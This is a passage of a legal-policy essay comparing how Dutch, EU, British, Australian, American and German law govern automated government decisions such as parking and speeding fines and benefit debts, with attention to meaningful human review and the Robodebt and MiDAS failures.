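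When police process camera data to prosecute criminal offences, an EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. It also bans purely automated decisions with adverse legal effects, unless a law permits them and gives people at least a right to human intervention.

### Reviewers who are too quick to count

A city cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone click "approve". Jak and Bastiaans (2018), in *De betekenis van de AVG voor geautomatiseerde besluitvorming door de overheid*, explain that a decision still counts as solely automated if an official routinely adopts the computer's result. To count as human involvement, the official must have real influence on the decision and the power to decide otherwise. Jak and Bastiaans contrast such routine approval with SyRI, a Dutch system that flagged possible benefit fraud. Investigators looked into each flag before any penalty followed, so the system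 did not make the decision.

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, human involvement is meaningful only if the employee has all the relevant information, including anything the person concerned could add, and enough training to understand roughly how the system reached its result. The employee must also be able and willing to disagree with the system's result. Time pressure can make the involvement so slight that the decision counts as solely automated.

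A Dutch reviewer who spends three seconds on a photo of a parked car and hears nothing from the driver may well fail this test, while a warden who walks up to the car is much more likely to pass.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder to rely on a token human. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score predicting whether a woman would repay a loan, and the lender refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA could deny making the decision and the lender could not explain the score.

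A scan car's flag differs from a credit score because it reports a parked car rather than predicting someone's behavior, and because one municipality may be responsible for both the flag and the fine. The court's reasoning still seems relevant to a reviewer who adopts nearly every flag. A high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless, since accurate flags would produce one too. Planting wrong flags in the queue and counting how many the reviewer rejects would provide better evidence. A municipality whose reviewers reject only 2 of every 100 planted errors would struggle to convince a court that their involvement is meaningful.

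In June 2026 the Dutch interior minister, Heerma, told parliament that the GDPR "in principle" does not allow fully automated decisions. If the scan-car reviewers' checks are too superficial to count as human review, the municipalities are already making automated decisions in the legal sense and need an exception to that rule.

### Does the Dutch exception cover parking?

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a country authorise automated decisions by law if the law also protects people's rights and interests. The Netherlands did so in Article 40 of its GDPR implementation act, which allows automated decisions that are necessary for a legal duty or a public task, unless they involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate someone's traits or behaviour).

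The explanatory memorandum, published by the Tweede Kamer, gives these examples: fines under the Dutch traffic penalties act, speeding offences established without human involvement, child benefit, and adjustments to student finance when a parent's income changes. The government reasoned that a human adds nothing when the agency has hardly any room for judgement. It also thought such decisions avoid the danger Article 22 addresses, that of holding a group's characteristics against an individual who may not share them.

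Heerma's statement is therefore correct as a general rule, but it omits an exception that clearly covers ordinary speeding fines. The Dutch Supreme Court had already accepted automated traffic penalties in 2016, before the GDPR applied. Verbaan (2016) discusses the case in *Geautomatiseerd handhaven, zonder automatische verificatie van bijzondere omstandigheden*. It concerned a €130 penalty for a missed vehicle inspection, which a computer had detected by comparing registers. An appeal court objected that the law allowed officials to impose the penalty but did not oblige them to, so someone should have been able to consider special circumstances first. The Supreme Court held that the law did not require this check before the penalty.

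Verbaan finds the ruling understandable, partly because the European Court of Human Rights gives weight to whether a person can challenge a fine before a judge afterwards. But Verbaan notes that the act still requires an authorised official to impose the penalty, and that notifying the owner beforehand would have been workable. Verbaan would also prefer parliament to explicitly approve new kinds of automated enforcement instead of leaving the courts to judge each one.

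The exception less clearly covers parking fines. Most Dutch parking fines are legally additional tax assessments, which the memorandum does not mention. But its list only gives examples, and collecting a municipal tax is a public task, so the exception probably applies. The weakest point is the requirement that automation be "necessary". Municipalities already review every flag, and a three-second review costs only a few cents, so a driver could argue that full automation is merely convenient. A municipality could reply that the government did not interpret "necessary" that strictly when it included speeding fines.

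The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on bills, thought the GDPR called for a specific law for each kind of decision instead of this general exception. Jak and Bastiaans also prefer specific laws, because legislators would then have to consider whether each algorithm was necessary and proportionate. The government thought such laws would make public administration too rigid.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes a position between the two. It accepts Article 40 as a legal basis for automation, but finds that it lacks the safeguards the GDPR requires. Somebody therefore has to check, for each automated process, whether general administrative law and the rest of the GDPR protect people well enough. A municipality that hides the photograph until a driver objects, and demands payment before considering the objection, would struggle to show that they do.

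Article 22 also restricts automated decisions that use health data, and a register of disabled people's parking cards arguably reveals something about the cardholders' health. A system that ignored the register would wrongly fine more cardholders, so a municipality needs a clear legal basis for using the register.

The ban on profiling can also make leniency harder. Jak and Bastiaans note that a fixed speeding fine involves no profiling, but a fine that depends on whether the driver has offended before may involve it. A scheme that warns first offenders and fines only repeat offenders might therefore lose the protection of Article 40 and need its own law, even though it is kinder to drivers.

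The text of Article 40 has stayed the same, although the bill in *Eerste Kamer's Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming (2025)* amended many other parts of the act. At least part of that bill was in force by September 2026. Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewording it in November 2025. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states did not settle their negotiating position until October 2026 and still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

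### Statutes that permit a computer to decide

Some countries address automation through the ordinary law on who may make official decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament later gave the tax authority a similar power, which settled the dispute over late-filing penalties. Australia's social security law treats a decision by an approved computer program as the decision of the official in charge.

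Without such a provision, a rule meant to keep humans in charge may leave people unable to rely on what an agency's computer produces. In *Pintarich* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. The tax office later said it had not agreed to this. A majority of the court sided with the office, holding there had been no decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one.

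Legal permission to use a computer does not make the resulting decisions lawful. Australia already had such a provision when Robodebt began, but the scheme was still unlawful. The royal commission recommended a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the government began consulting on one in November 2024. From 10 December 2026, a narrower change will require federal agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies any use of computer programs to make, or help make, decisions that significantly affect people. Such a disclosure would have shown Robodebt's victims that a computer was involved, but not that its calculations were wrong.

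American states often require human review by statute. Washington's traffic camera law, which governs Seattle's scheme, requires an authorised reviewer to inspect the images and certify the facts. California's red-light camera law requires law enforcement to review and approve each citation before the driver receives it. A city in either state that wanted full automation would first need the legislature to change the law, however accurate its cameras were. Federal due process is less demanding, since *Mathews v. Eldridge* tends to allow review after the penalty when the sum is small.

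Michigan's legislature imposed a similar requirement for much more serious decisions after the MiDAS scandal. The unemployment agency may no longer find fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the violation was intentional. Mandatory review is more useful here than for red-light photographs because the employee has to judge intent, which the records do not establish.

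### Germany and the absence of discretion

Germany has the clearest rule on which decisions an agency may automate. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to fully automate an administrative act only if a law permits it and the agency has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

Discretion here means choosing what to do once the facts are established, such as whether to order a shopkeeper to remove a sign. A margin of assessment is freedom to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal condition, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. A fee that depends only on the size of a bin involves neither. Jak and Bastiaans take much the same view of Dutch law, on the grounds that nobody can program every circumstance that might matter to a discretionary decision.

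Germany's section 35a doesn't apply to speeding fines, because speeding is a regulatory offence with its own procedure. Under that procedure, the authority has discretion over whether to prosecute. It also has to give the accused a chance to comment, and has to identify the driver instead of fining the registered owner. So even if section 35a did apply, speeding would not meet its requirements, although it is one of the most mechanical offences. A legislature could remove the discretion by making every fine compulsory, but officials could then no longer show drivers leniency.

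German tax law offers a better model for handling unusual cases. The tax office can assess a return entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to look at it. The form must contain a free-text field where taxpayers can explain anything they think needs human attention, and an entry there sends the return to an official. For instance, someone who has rented a flat to their sister at a low rent can explain the arrangement before the computer applies the standard rule. It is sensible to let taxpayers decide whether their case is unusual because the computer may have no way to detect it.

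Drivers cannot use such a field before a scan car passes, because they do not know it is coming. But a parking app could let delivery drivers record that they are unloading, and the city could send those cases to a warden. Some people would abuse this, so the city would have to check a few claims. It would still need far fewer visits than sending a warden to every flagged car.

The same tax law regulates the software that selects risky returns. Officials must examine a sufficient number of randomly chosen returns as well as those the software selects, and the tax authorities must regularly review whether the system works. They may not publish details of the selection rules if this would help people evade tax. That secrecy is reasonable for fraud checks but unnecessary for parking, where drivers should be able to see what counts as a breach.

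### A right to a human afterwards

Britain has moved furthest from requiring a reviewer. Under its old version of Article 22, an organisation could make a significant automated decision only on one of a few specific grounds. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed such decisions, subject to safeguards, but it still restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

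The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a hurried signature may not be enough to exempt a decision from the rules. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Similar rules apply to the police. Data protection law therefore lets a British council automate more easily than a Dutch municipality, but other laws on parking or traffic may still require a reviewer.

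EU law also gives people a right to human review after an automated decision. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice explained that a national law authorising such decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. That seems to partly answer the question a Dutch member of parliament asked about handling objections automatically. A municipality that relied on Article 40 to issue fines could not let software reject every objection with no human involved. It could probably let software accept the obvious ones, such as an objection with a valid parking receipt, because cancelling a fine quickly harms nobody.

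Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform can remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, it cannot decide the complaint by automation alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. A similar rule would suit parking appeals.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on those it lists as high-risk. The list includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, such as software that controls signals at a junction. A scan car that only records unpaid parking is unlikely to qualify, because it does not serve that safety function. Heerma referred to "regular" AI systems in municipal enforcement, whose users need to know enough about the risks of AI. Cameras that detect phones are harder to classify, because the list also covers some tools that help police evaluate evidence of crimes.

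The EU AI Act classes as high-risk the AI that public bodies use to decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. It applies to systems that make inferences and does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, although a crude formula can do just as much damage. Robodebt's averaging and the logic trees in MiDAS were rules written by people, so the Act would probably not have covered either scheme.

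Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must allow effective human oversight, and the people overseeing them must be aware of automation bias. But for most of these systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. EU legislators have also postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to De Smedt's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The Council gave its final approval in June, EUbusiness reports in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

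### A speeding fine and a benefit debt

The table applies the four lines to a €100 speeding fine and a demand to repay €5,000 in benefits.

| Line | Speeding fine | Benefit debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significance of effect | Covered by Article 22, because a fine has a legal effect | Covered for the same reason, and serious in practice too |
| Absence of discretion | A computer may decide if every recorded breach must lead to a fine | A computer may apply the formula, but not judge blame or whether to waive the debt |
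| Legislative permission | Given in the Netherlands; refused for cameras in Washington and California | Given in Britain and Australia |
| Access to a human afterwards | Adequate if the driver can get a quick answer before paying | Inadequate if the person never sees the letter or needs the money for rent |

Article 22's test of significance does not distinguish between these cases because both have legal effects, but a limit on the total penalties one person could face would do so.

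The German test is better because it would keep a computer from deciding whether somebody had committed fraud. Dutch law on benefit fines shows why that matters. According to a parliamentary document (Tweede Kamer, 2016), the country's highest social security court rejected fixed fines for people who fail to report information. The agency has to adjust each fine to the seriousness of the breach, how far the person was to blame and the circumstances.

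But limiting automation to decisions that involve no discretion would not have stopped Robodebt, because the benefit formula was mechanical and the error was in the evidence. German agencies also have a general duty to establish the facts, which should prevent them from treating a yearly average as proof of fortnightly income.

When a legislature permits automation, somebody is accountable for the choice to automate, but the value of that permission depends on how specific it is. Legislators can allow a computer to make "any decision" without debating averaging. If they had been required to list the permitted evidence, they might have noticed the problem before the first letter went out. Parliament cannot write such a law for every car park, but a council can set similar limits in a public by-law.

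Access to a human reviewer after the penalty is issued suits speeding fines best, provided the authority suspends payment while the driver waits for an answer. In Michigan, many people never saw the accusation against them, so a law that relies on this safeguard should require the agency to show that the notice arrived, or at least to try a second way of reaching the person, before it collects any money.
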